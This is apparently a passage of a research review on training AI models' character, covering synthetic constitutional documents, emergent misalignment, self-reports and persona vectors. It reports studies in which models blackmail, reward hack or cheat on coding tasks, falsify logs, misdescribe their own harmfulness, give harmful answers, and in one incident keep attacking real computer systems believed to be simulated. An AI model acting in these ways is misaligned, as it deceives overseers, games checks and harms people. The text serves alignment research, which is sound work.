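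On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the aligned copy did best and the misaligned copy worst. All three copies scored much higher than those Tice and colleagues tested, and the gap between the aligned and misaligned copies was smaller. It was smaller still on questions from the AI safety textbook.

In seven chat tests, the gap mostly vanished. The aligned copy did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned copy on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. They scored about the same on the other five tests, which covered topics such as deception and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. Oddly, both did at least as well as the copy without documents on every test, and substantially better on blackmail and well-being.

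The agent tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned copy behaved best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, but worst on one about verifying a long document. The three copies' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

If the documents had given the models a character, opposite documents should have produced opposite characters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document instead made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the models, perhaps helping them learn good behaviour from later training. Suppose Pell's developer trained a model on articles about a spendthrift Pell and the model became thriftier. The articles would have taught it to think about money without giving it the spendthrift's values. The researchers also suggest that the documents may have made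 the models better at recognising tests.

This complicates Anthropic's result, because its main comparison was with models trained on no synthetic documents. Part of the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% might come from training on any text about AI ethics, rather than from Claude's particular values. We don't know how much, but training another model on an opposing constitution would show this. Exposure to AI ethics is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because different types of constitutional document had different effects.

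### Characters that faded in emails

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements and had a larger model answer users in line with them. They trained the small models to prefer those answers to their own. Each trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers finetuned it on both.

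The training changed more than the listed traits. The researchers had each model choose between two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and act on its choice without naming it. A judge model then identified the trait from the response. The researchers used many such choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. The models also chose traits opposed to the intended character less often, although the constitutions described only what the character should be like.

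Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its letter. That is plausible, but many of these traits are closely related or opposed. A gentle assistant, for example, can hardly also be arrogant. The same larger model also supplied the answers for all three smaller models, which would make them more alike even if they learned only its style.

To see whether the characters were more than role-play, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the 11 characters from their chat replies. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a character's replies and rarely attributes other replies to that character. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style and the trained model then continued. The classifier still recognised the intended character with an F1 of 0.95 for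 Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the training on self-written transcripts, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84. Qwen again scored lowest, and a post on Interconnects, the newsletter of co-author Nathan Lambert, describes its built-in personality as harder to change.

The earlier tests all took place in chat. A follow-up in May 2026 tested ten of the characters on agent tasks, excluding the malicious one. The models received a long system prompt, a list of tools and a user's request, and worked through simulated steps until they sent an email. The same classifier then predicted the character from the email.

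| Models tested | F1 in chat | F1 in agents' emails |
|---|---|---|
| After full character training | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| Before training on self-written transcripts | not reported | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Original models | not reported | near chance |

Guessing would score about 0.09, so the characters had weakened but were still detectable. Some weakened much more than others. The self-written transcripts evidently helped in this format too.

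### A weak character or a sensible one

A person who is sarcastic with friends will probably write a plain email to a supplier, and this change of tone is consistent with a single persona. The classifier would count the email as a failure because it was trained to recognise sarcasm from chats, which don't show how the same character would write an email. Lower recognition is therefore weak evidence of scattered dispositions.

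An additional experiment counts against the charitable reading that the models dropped their jokes because jokes don't suit emails. The models drafted emails under the same system prompt with the agent instructions removed. Most of the loss came from the agent setting, and only some from writing an email. If the charitable reading were right, the models should have dropped their jokes about as much in the drafts. But these models are small, and managing tools and a long prompt may have left them less able to maintain a style.

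To learn how recognisable a character should be in such emails, researchers could give a strong model the character's full description and have it do the same tasks. If its emails also sounded plain, the plainness of the small models' emails would not be evidence against a coherent persona. Researchers could also predict which characters should fade. Sarcasm and impulsiveness have little place in business emails, whereas a loving assistant should still sound considerate. If the characters faded as predicted, the fading would itself be evidence of a coherent persona.

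What an email does is more important than how it sounds. Pell's message to its client about the overnight job may be dry, provided it reports the mistake and the cost. Similarly, a loving assistant that has to cancel a frail customer's journey might be brief but offer to arrange another. The email test did not examine such choices, so it shows that a manner of speaking learned in chat carries over poorly to agent tasks, but not whether values carry over.

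### How far training in one context reaches

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why some learned behaviour spreads to other contexts and some does not. It proposes that a model has a default persona, which appears when no system prompt tells the model how to behave, and that this persona influences the more specific ones that prompts produce. On this account, training in a context close to the default should change behaviour everywhere, while training in a distant context should have a more local effect.

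They finetuned two small models to show four behaviours, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. For each of the 120 resulting models, they calculated how narrowly the behaviour had spread:

Δ = *B*(training prompt) − average *B*(other prompts)

Here *B* is the rate of the behaviour. For example, a model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under others has a Δ of 60 percentage points. Before the finetuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default, and this distance correlated with Δ at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. In another experiment, they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default. When the model later learned flattery under the playful prompt, the flattery spread more widely, and Δ fell from 26 points to about 6.

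This gives a developer a reason to teach Pell's values without an elaborate system prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the values will hold under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them when tested without one. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it accepted 26%, compared with zero for the original model. The default persona had some influence under the new prompt but didn't determine the behaviour. A long set of agent instructions, or a new name, might weaken Pell's character in a similar way.

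However, the experiments varied system prompts before ordinary requests and did not include long tasks with tools. They also measured how far the training context was from the default, whereas a new name or an agent task changes the test context. A natural next step would be to measure how far the test context is from the default and check whether that distance predicts how much of a character disappears.

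### Rewards that agree with the character

To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only general training on chats and agent tasks. The second was trained on constitutional documents before the same general training. The third was trained on the documents and then on carefully written chats about harmlessness. The fourth was trained on the documents and then on carefully written chats about the model's own values. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour in all four.

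The versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout, on both the agent tests and the broader audit. They engaged in less misconduct and showed more actively admirable behaviour. The documents and the rewards seemed to reinforce each other.

It was a fairly gentle test, because the rewards reinforced the same values as the documents. The researchers say they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Pell's developer can conclude from the experiment that rewards for honest reporting won't erase the honesty Pell learned from articles, but can conclude little about the effect of rewards for a clean log.

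The format of reinforcement learning also mattered. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety chats, and the model then improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though it never needed the tools in those chats and always had a user to talk to. Part of the gap between chat and agent tasks may therefore come from superficial cues. A model with a fully coherent character should behave well with tools even if it saw no tool descriptions in training.

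### Rewards that ignore or oppose it

OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical questions, so the rewards neither favoured nor opposed the documents. During reinforcement learning, alignment still improved on every chat test except blackmail. Outside the multiple-choice questions, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model had read.

Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness in their shipping experiment, where following the charter was also the most profitable choice during training. The charter documents raised the rate at which a Gemma 4 model later followed the charter by 34 percentage points with supervised finetuning on these ambiguous cases, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning on the same task. Another version, which reasoned before answering, often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable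 crew anyway. The researchers aren't sure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for acting directly against the character they had taught it. They first used documents, chats and reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, which contained rules about harm, honesty and gaming evaluations, as well as preferences for certain cheeses and for America. They then rewarded some copies for answering harmful requests in a disguised format, and others for cheating on coding tasks.

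The character did little to stop the models from learning the behavior that was rewarded. Halfway through training on the disguised requests, the character-trained models gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The character-trained models also learned to cheat at coding, even when the researchers mixed in rewards for following the constitution. But after the same training, they cheated about half as often as the original model in chat tasks unlike the coding environments. Training on the disguised requests made the original model lie more often but barely changed how often the character-trained models lied.

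Part of the character therefore survived, mainly outside the area where the rewards opposed it. We would expect this if the dispositions were separate, since the rewards changed one without changing the others much. The models may also have kept a single character but made an exception where the rewards opposed it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Pell could similarly go on valuing candour while deciding that it does not apply to an overnight log.

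In one version of the constitution, a preference for America justified all the other rules, including a preference for certain cheeses, and the model cited American interests when asked about its choices. Later reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for America, but the cheese preference mostly survived. If the cheese preference had depended on the preference for America, it should have weakened too, so the model seems to have learned the explanation without basing the preference on it. Khursheed and colleagues trained on each constitution only once, so this deserves another test.

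Khursheed and colleagues suggest that opposing rewards may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. In one, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after persuading itself that they were simulated. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, so a perfect score evidently doesn't rule out other misconduct.

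There may be ways to protect a character during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the responses of a chosen reference persona. In their experiment, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains. But preventing one bad behavior is easier than preserving a whole character, and the method assumes that the reference persona is worth preserving.

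### Why the results differ

The experiments on Claude, OpenAI's model and the emails differ in almost every respect.

| | Claude | OpenAI | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Constitution and stories | Various AIs in dilemmas | Answers and reflections in character |
| Later training | General chats, then rewards for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | None |
| Model | Haiku and Sonnet classes | Similar to o4-mini | Under 10 billion parameters |
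| Agent test | Harming others to reach a goal | Rule-breaking and cheating | Recognisable style |
| Result | Large improvement | No consistent effect | Much weaker character |

The email result is the easiest to reconcile with the others because it concerns style. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile, but they differ less than the headline results suggest, because OpenAI's aligned documents did reduce blackmail.

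The documents may explain the difference. Anthropic's describe one character in detail, while OpenAI's show many different AIs, each making a single decision. Detailed documents about a named character may work better, but they can't be essential, because Anthropic's 14 million tokens of fiction also improved behaviour, with less than a twentieth as much text as OpenAI used.

Explaining the reasons doesn't account for the difference either, because OpenAI's documents also said why the AI had rejected the alternative. The evidence on whether reasons help is mixed. They helped when Claude's training examples included explicit reasoning, and Li and colleagues found that explanations made models less likely to twist their rules. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no difference between constitutions with and without a motivation, but the motivation they tested was unusual, because it gave American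 interests as the reason for being honest. Perhaps reasons help only if they are good ones or if the model practises using them.

In OpenAI's results, the effect weakened from familiar questions to chats and agent tasks because those tests were less like the training documents. This doesn't explain why Anthropic's results were different. OpenAI's documents were about AIs deciding whether to misbehave, which is closer to blackmail than the ordinary conversations in many of Anthropic's stories.

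Later training seems the most promising explanation. Anthropic followed its documents with general chats taken from the training of its own models, in which the assistant presumably already behaved rather like Claude. These chats could have linked the assistant to the character in the documents, as in the persona binding that Minder and colleagues describe. OpenAI's training on mathematics and code contained little that could form such a link. This explanation would also fit the Gemini 3 Flash study, where chats demonstrating the traits produced more reliable gains than documents. However, it is harder to reconcile with the results of Khursheed and colleagues. They used documents, matching chats and matching rewards, but their models still behaved no better than the original in a similar agent test, and two of the three behaved somewhat worse. In some versions of that test the agent's goal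 is to serve American interests, so a constitution that favours America may have worsened the models' behaviour.

Differences between the models may also matter. Claude had a lot of room to improve, with a blackmail rate of 65%, whereas OpenAI's model already scored well on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also had its models reason before they acted, while Anthropic turned extended reasoning off when it created its advice and near-copy datasets. In the shipping experiment, reasoning let the model consider the charter and then disregard it.

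None of these studies compares the two approaches by changing one factor at a time. The most useful comparison would train copies of one base model on either Anthropic's documents or OpenAI's, then on either general chats in the assistant's intended character or technical problems alone. That requires four models, plus controls trained without the documents. If the chats matter most, each set of documents should work only when the chats follow it. Further copies could be trained on documents with opposing values, to measure how much of the effect comes from training on text about AI ethics, whatever values it expresses.

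We also lack a controlled test that trains a model on constitutional documents and then puts it through extensive reinforcement learning for ordinary skills. Such reinforcement learning is closer to what a deployed model goes through than rewards for harmlessness are. None of the agent studies left some of a character's traits out of all its training and then measured those traits together after reinforcement learning. For Pell, that would mean checking whether the model that reports its overnight mistake also refuses to flatter the client, stays patient with a failing tool and declines to rent the extra computers.

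## Whether self-description and behaviour agree

If Pell has a coherent persona, it should describe itself roughly as it acts. When a client asks what Pell does about its own mistakes, it should answer that it reports them, and the log of the overnight job should contain the report. If Pell learned talking about candour and practising it as separate habits, the answer and the log may not match. A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because some coherent characters misdescribe themselves, as when a swindler claims to be honest, which swindlers usually do.

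Most research on this question uses models with emergent misalignment, because their behaviour has changed so much that their self-descriptions should have changed too.

### Insecure code and a change of character

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. The finetuned model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a willingness to harm people. A model finetuned on secure code didn't give such answers.

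The best-known figure from this experiment, a misalignment rate of 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one test, models finished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

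Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models had mostly learned the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment with little loss of coding performance. The delay doesn't rule out a change of character, since evidence for a character can build up before that character becomes the most probable one.

Researchers read the result as a change of persona because the flawed code in the training data and the model's praise for Nazis share no vocabulary or format, but the same sort of person might produce both. In a second control, Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for teaching, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. This seemed to support the persona reading, because it suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code.

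In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest training activated something the model already represented. The written reasoning of some of their models referred to other identities, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

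The teaching control now looks less convincing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the control's data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts mentioned educational purposes. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. The researchers describe such models as having "conditional personas".

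In all these datasets, the assistant itself writes the flawed code or bad advice, so they are demonstrations and bear only by analogy on values taught through documents. The analogy is useful because no example states the broader values. The code doesn't mention admiring dictators or how the model should describe itself, so a changed self-description counts as an unmentioned trait. Pell's articles, by contrast, describe Pell outright, and the model could repeat the description without acting on it.

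### Self-ratings that follow behaviour

Early results suggested that misaligned models describe themselves fairly accurately. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to realign the same models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

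At each stage, a judge model scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts. Each model also rated itself, for instance as harmless or harmful, in four ways: choosing a word, giving a number, using a graded scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the words. The original models scored close to zero on both measures, where 1 is the most harmful.

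| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. Nobody had trained the models to call themselves harmful, so this is evidence that changing a model's behaviour can also change how it describes itself. However, much of the correlation probably comes from the large difference between original and misaligned models, so it is weaker evidence about whether self-ratings can distinguish two models at the same stage.

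After training on correct answers, the trivia models' self-ratings fell much further than their harmfulness did (second row of the table). The gap was mainly in the two smaller models, since the largest recovered most of its good behaviour. A developer who relied on self-ratings would have overestimated how fully the smaller two had been repaired.

### Coherent and inverted personas

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that whether a model's self-description agrees with its behaviour depends on the training data. The researchers finetuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets: risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice, bad legal advice, bad security advice and insecure code. They asked each model 350 provocative questions and counted an answer as harmful if a judge model scored it above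 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

In the main test of self-description, each model read 150 pairs of descriptions, each pair describing an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and chose the system it resembled more. In one pair, the aligned system challenges harmful stereotypes, and the misaligned one considers gender equality unnecessary. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time.

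All six models nevertheless gave harmful answers. The worst of ten answers to each question was harmful 87% to 93% of the time for the three models that identified as misaligned, and 65% (code), 97% (security) and 92% (legal) of the time for the three that identified as aligned. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent-persona models and the second inverted-persona models. "Coherent" here means only that a model's conduct matches its self-report, not that its persona holds across situations.

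Next, each model was shown one of its own answers beside a substitute and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own harmful ones 14% of the time.

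This nearly repeats the earlier test, so it provides little independent confirmation. Each harmful answer was paired with a harmless substitute, and each harmless answer with a harmful one. A model that always chose the harmful text would seem to recognise its harmful answers and disown its harmless ones, even if it recognised nothing. The result therefore shows which kind of answer each model associates with itself.

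Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar but less extreme division.

| Training data | Chooses the misaligned description | Picks its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |

The worst-of-ten figures exaggerate the mismatch for insecure code. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of at least one in ten tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 65% when *p* is 10%. The true average rate is somewhat higher because some questions are more provocative. A model that mostly behaves well and has to choose between two extreme descriptions might reasonably choose the aligned one. This explanation is weaker for the security model, whose worst-of-ten figure of 97% implies a rate of about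 30% or more. The models that identified as misaligned had lower worst-of-ten figures than the security model did.

Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data causes the division. Subject matter is an unlikely cause, since it is hard to see why bad medical advice would change a model's self-image and bad legal advice would not. The three datasets that produced coherent personas all come from earlier work by Turner and colleagues, while the other three come from two other papers. Differences in how each group produced its examples might therefore matter more than the topics.

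A defender of the persona selection model could say that the inverted models learned a malicious character who also lies about being malicious, but the evidence doesn't particularly favour this. When asked to predict how a judge would score their answers, all six models underestimated the harmfulness of their harmful answers and overestimated that of their harmless ones. They made the same errors when they rated other models' answers, which a liar would have less reason to do. But a model that tends to guess the middle of the scale would make these errors too, so the test tells us little about whether the models were lying.

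The inverted models' self-descriptions had shifted from the original model's, though the forced-choice question did not show it. On a graded scale from aligned (0) to misaligned (1), the inverted models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original.

Self-ratings could also change while behaviour stayed about the same. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on the financial, sports or medical advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models finetuned only on the advice, but gave harmful answers about as often.

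Weckauff and colleagues then looked for conduct and self-assessment in the models' internal activity. At every eighth layer, they subtracted the average activity during harmless answers from the average during harmful ones to get a direction for harmful conduct. They calculated a second direction from the models' ratings of themselves as misaligned and as aligned. The cosine of the angle between the two directions would be 1 if they were the same. It was close to zero in all six models, so the directions were nearly at right angles.

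The researchers suggest that models encode harmful conduct and self-assessment independently, so one could change without the other. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the models fall into two groups, because the directions for conduct and self-assessment were just as far apart in the models whose conduct and self-reports agreed. The separation is also less striking because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The tasks also differ in format as well as content, since the conduct task calls for opinions and advice and the self-assessment task mostly for a word or a number.

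### One malign persona or damage to all of them

Models that describe themselves accurately and models that don't might both have acquired a new persona. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful finetuning also damages the model's general ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. They call this persona-model collapse.

Suppose Pell acquires a malign persona, and a user then asks it to play a kindly schoolteacher. Pell's own conduct has become worse, but the schoolteacher should be as convincing as before, because the model can still play its full range of characters. After a collapse, even the schoolteacher's opinions would be cruder, and she might answer the same question differently each time. Costa and Vicente think a model can acquire a malign persona and collapse at the same time.

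To test this, they finetuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and finetuned control versions on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. In each role, it rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each.

The answers became more extreme after finetuning. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 19% of the time before finetuning, 48% after finetuning on secure code and 73% after finetuning on insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, secure code made almost no difference, but insecure code raised the rate of extreme answers from 30% to 60%.

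The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured stability as the inverse of the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers. Stability fell by an average of 75% after finetuning on insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss came from finetuning of any kind. The size of the changes between repeated answers is better evidence for their hypothesis. In GPT-4o, the same character's ratings of the same statement differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, 2 after secure code and none before finetuning.

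General damage to the models doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task that used the same answer format.

Other results count against the idea that training on insecure code simply switches a model to a villain persona. When the original models played toxic characters, their answers gave little weight to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings across the board, including for care and fairness. This broadly fits Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model, which also described itself as good.

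Costa and Vicente also compared how Qwen3 represented 1,000 characters internally. They used the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance between characters along direction *i*. The ratio is 10 if ten directions contribute equally and 1 if a single direction accounts for all the variance. Moving every character by the same amount towards malice would not change it. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and this fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. But the gap was only about half a percentage point when averaged over all 94 layers, and there was only one training run of each kind.

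"Collapse" seems too strong a word for these effects, because the evidence is better for a loss of nuance and stability than for a loss of distinction between characters. If the characters had blurred together, their average answers should have become more alike. Instead, the spread between characters rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code. For example, two characters who used to answer 2 and 3 might now answer 0 and 5, which is cruder but no less distinct.

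If a model's answers about a character can swing from one end of the scale to the other, a single self-description is a poor sample, and a mismatch with the model's behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the model is deceptive or has a hidden persona.

### When questionnaires predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied self-reports in 11 chat models with no harmful finetuning. They suspected that earlier studies had found little agreement between self-reports and behaviour partly because those studies used the Big Five, a questionnaire about broad traits such as conscientiousness. Even in people, such traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20, while stated intentions correlate at about 0.47. The researchers therefore wrote questions about specific behaviour, based on a psychological theory in which intentions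 predict actions. For instance, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, whereas a Big Five item might be about caution in general.

The models then did four tasks:

- In a card game, they decided how many risky cards to turn over.
- To measure sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree, and answered again.
- To measure honesty, they stated how confident they were in factual answers and later reconsidered.
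- To measure implicit bias, they did a word-association test involving stereotypes.

Each model did every task in 54 conditions, which varied the sampling settings, system prompt and version of the questionnaire. The correlations therefore show whether a model displayed more of a tendency in the conditions where it reported more of it. Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing, as only 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant and two of those had the wrong sign. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but some of this agreement disappeared when they were in separate conversations.

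| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Behaviour in one session compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The first two columns of figures are correlations between self-report and behaviour, and the last shows how stable the behaviour was. The sycophancy result matters most for anyone who tests a model by interviewing it. The models' self-reports were fairly stable between sessions, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not. One version of the questionnaire asked about independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. Models that had just considered one of these policies tended to adopt it, as if the questions were a mild instruction. The agreement between self-report and behaviour therefore arose within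 the conversation and did not carry over to new ones.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed clear agreement across separate sessions. In the largest reversal, the correlation for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

For implicit bias, however, self-reports predicted behaviour in the opposite direction from the one a developer would assume. The more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, even across separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed what the models report more than it changed their associations.

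The researchers also had the models adopt 30 different characters, hoping that a definite identity would restore agreement between self-reports and behaviour. The self-reports became more consistent between sessions, but behaviour still didn't match them, and none of the nine models that had lost agreement regained it. A model given a persona could therefore describe itself distinctively while acting much as it did before.

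These correlations can only detect agreement when the measures vary. If Pell always called itself candid and always was, they would miss the perfect agreement. Changing the random seed also shouldn't change a model's character, so a low correlation across conditions like these is only weak evidence against a persona. The experiment with 30 characters partly answers this objection, because its self-reports did vary. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that differences in self-report between models correlated with differences in behaviour, so questionnaires may still be useful for choosing between models.

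### What a self-report may reflect

A model's statement about itself may simply express its persona. If training on bad medical advice makes a malicious character more probable, the model will call itself misaligned without examining itself, because that character would do so. Weckauff and colleagues favour this explanation for their coherent-persona models. On this view, a self-report is another behaviour to predict from the persona, and its agreement with other behaviour is modest evidence of a persona.

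Alternatively, the model may have some access to its own internal states. Vaugrante and colleagues think their models represent their own tendencies closely enough to reveal them in answers to simple questions. They cite Binder and colleagues (2024), who found that models can be trained to predict their own outputs. Such access would be more valuable to a developer, because it could reveal traits that the persona would not admit to. But the evidence for it is thin. The Qwen models predicted the harmfulness of their answers poorly, even when they could see the answers, and several retrained GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as better than they were. A stronger test would check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model does with the same information.

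The model may also be repeating phrases from post-training, which teaches most assistants to call themselves helpful and harmless. Later finetuning could change their behaviour without changing those phrases. This would explain the inverted-persona models fairly well. It doesn't explain why finetuning on bad medical advice removed the phrases while bad legal advice didn't, or why the inverted models' graded self-ratings shifted partway toward their behaviour.

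The most serious concern with self-descriptions from a model trained on documents is that the model may be repeating phrases from those documents. Pell, for example, was trained on thousands of statements that Pell is candid. Gemini 3 Flash could list its intended traits before it reliably showed them. The models trained by Jose and Stastny praised reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned when they learned to reward hack. The emergent misalignment experiments avoid this problem because their training data contained almost no self-descriptions to repeat. Even there, self-reports were accurate for only some models.

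### Asking a model about its values

A developer should give more weight to a model's self-report of bad values than to a self-report of good ones. Suppose harmful models identify as misaligned half the time, as three of the six Qwen models did, and well-behaved models never do. If the developer starts with a 20% probability that a model is harmful, a self-report of misalignment raises that to 100%, while a self-report of alignment lowers it only to 11% (0.1/0.9). Six deliberately chosen datasets can't establish the real proportion, and reassuring answers would be even weaker evidence if a model had learned to conceal its values.

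The developer should ask Pell about specific conduct, in a different session from the behavioural test. If Pell explains its policy on reporting mistakes and then starts the overnight job in the same conversation, the explanation may act as an instruction.

A model with a conditional persona could accurately describe how it behaves in ordinary chat and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Pell's developer should therefore also question it under the overnight job's long system prompt and tool descriptions, and compare its answers with what it does under the same prompt.

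Self-reports are most informative about traits that the training text never mentioned, because the model can't have memorised a description of them. The developer could ask Pell in one session whether it would praise a customer's poor business plan to win an order, and in another session have it deal with such a customer. A copy of the model trained on articles about a lavish, tactful character should predict more flattery than Pell does, and also produce more. If the two copies differ only in their predictions, the articles have changed how the model talks about itself but not how it treats the customer.

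## Evidence from inside the network

A developer who can't rely on Pell's description of itself can look at the network activity that produces its behaviour. If Pell's frugality, candour and patience come from a single character, the network should represent that character somewhere, and changing this representation should change all three traits.

### Finding a direction and testing it

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space, and the farther the activations lie in that direction, the more the model shows the trait.

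To find a direction for candour, a researcher could have Pell answer the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be candid and once under an instruction to be evasive. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = mean(*h* | candid) − mean(*h* | evasive)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines persona vectors in this way. Both sets of answers address the same subjects, so those subjects mostly cancel out. Any other difference between the answers remains, so if the candid ones are also shorter, *v* partly represents brevity.

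The projection *h*·*v*/|*v*| measures how far the activations lie along the direction. A high projection during candid answers is only a correlation, so researchers test for a causal effect by changing the activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction, *h* ← *h* + α*v*. In ablation, they remove the activations' component along it, *h* ← *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, where *u* is *v* scaled to a length of one. If ablating *v* makes Pell evasive but ablating a random direction does not, Pell's candor probably depended on the component along *v*.

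A random control is necessary because any large disturbance can change behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions of the same length.

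### Persona vectors

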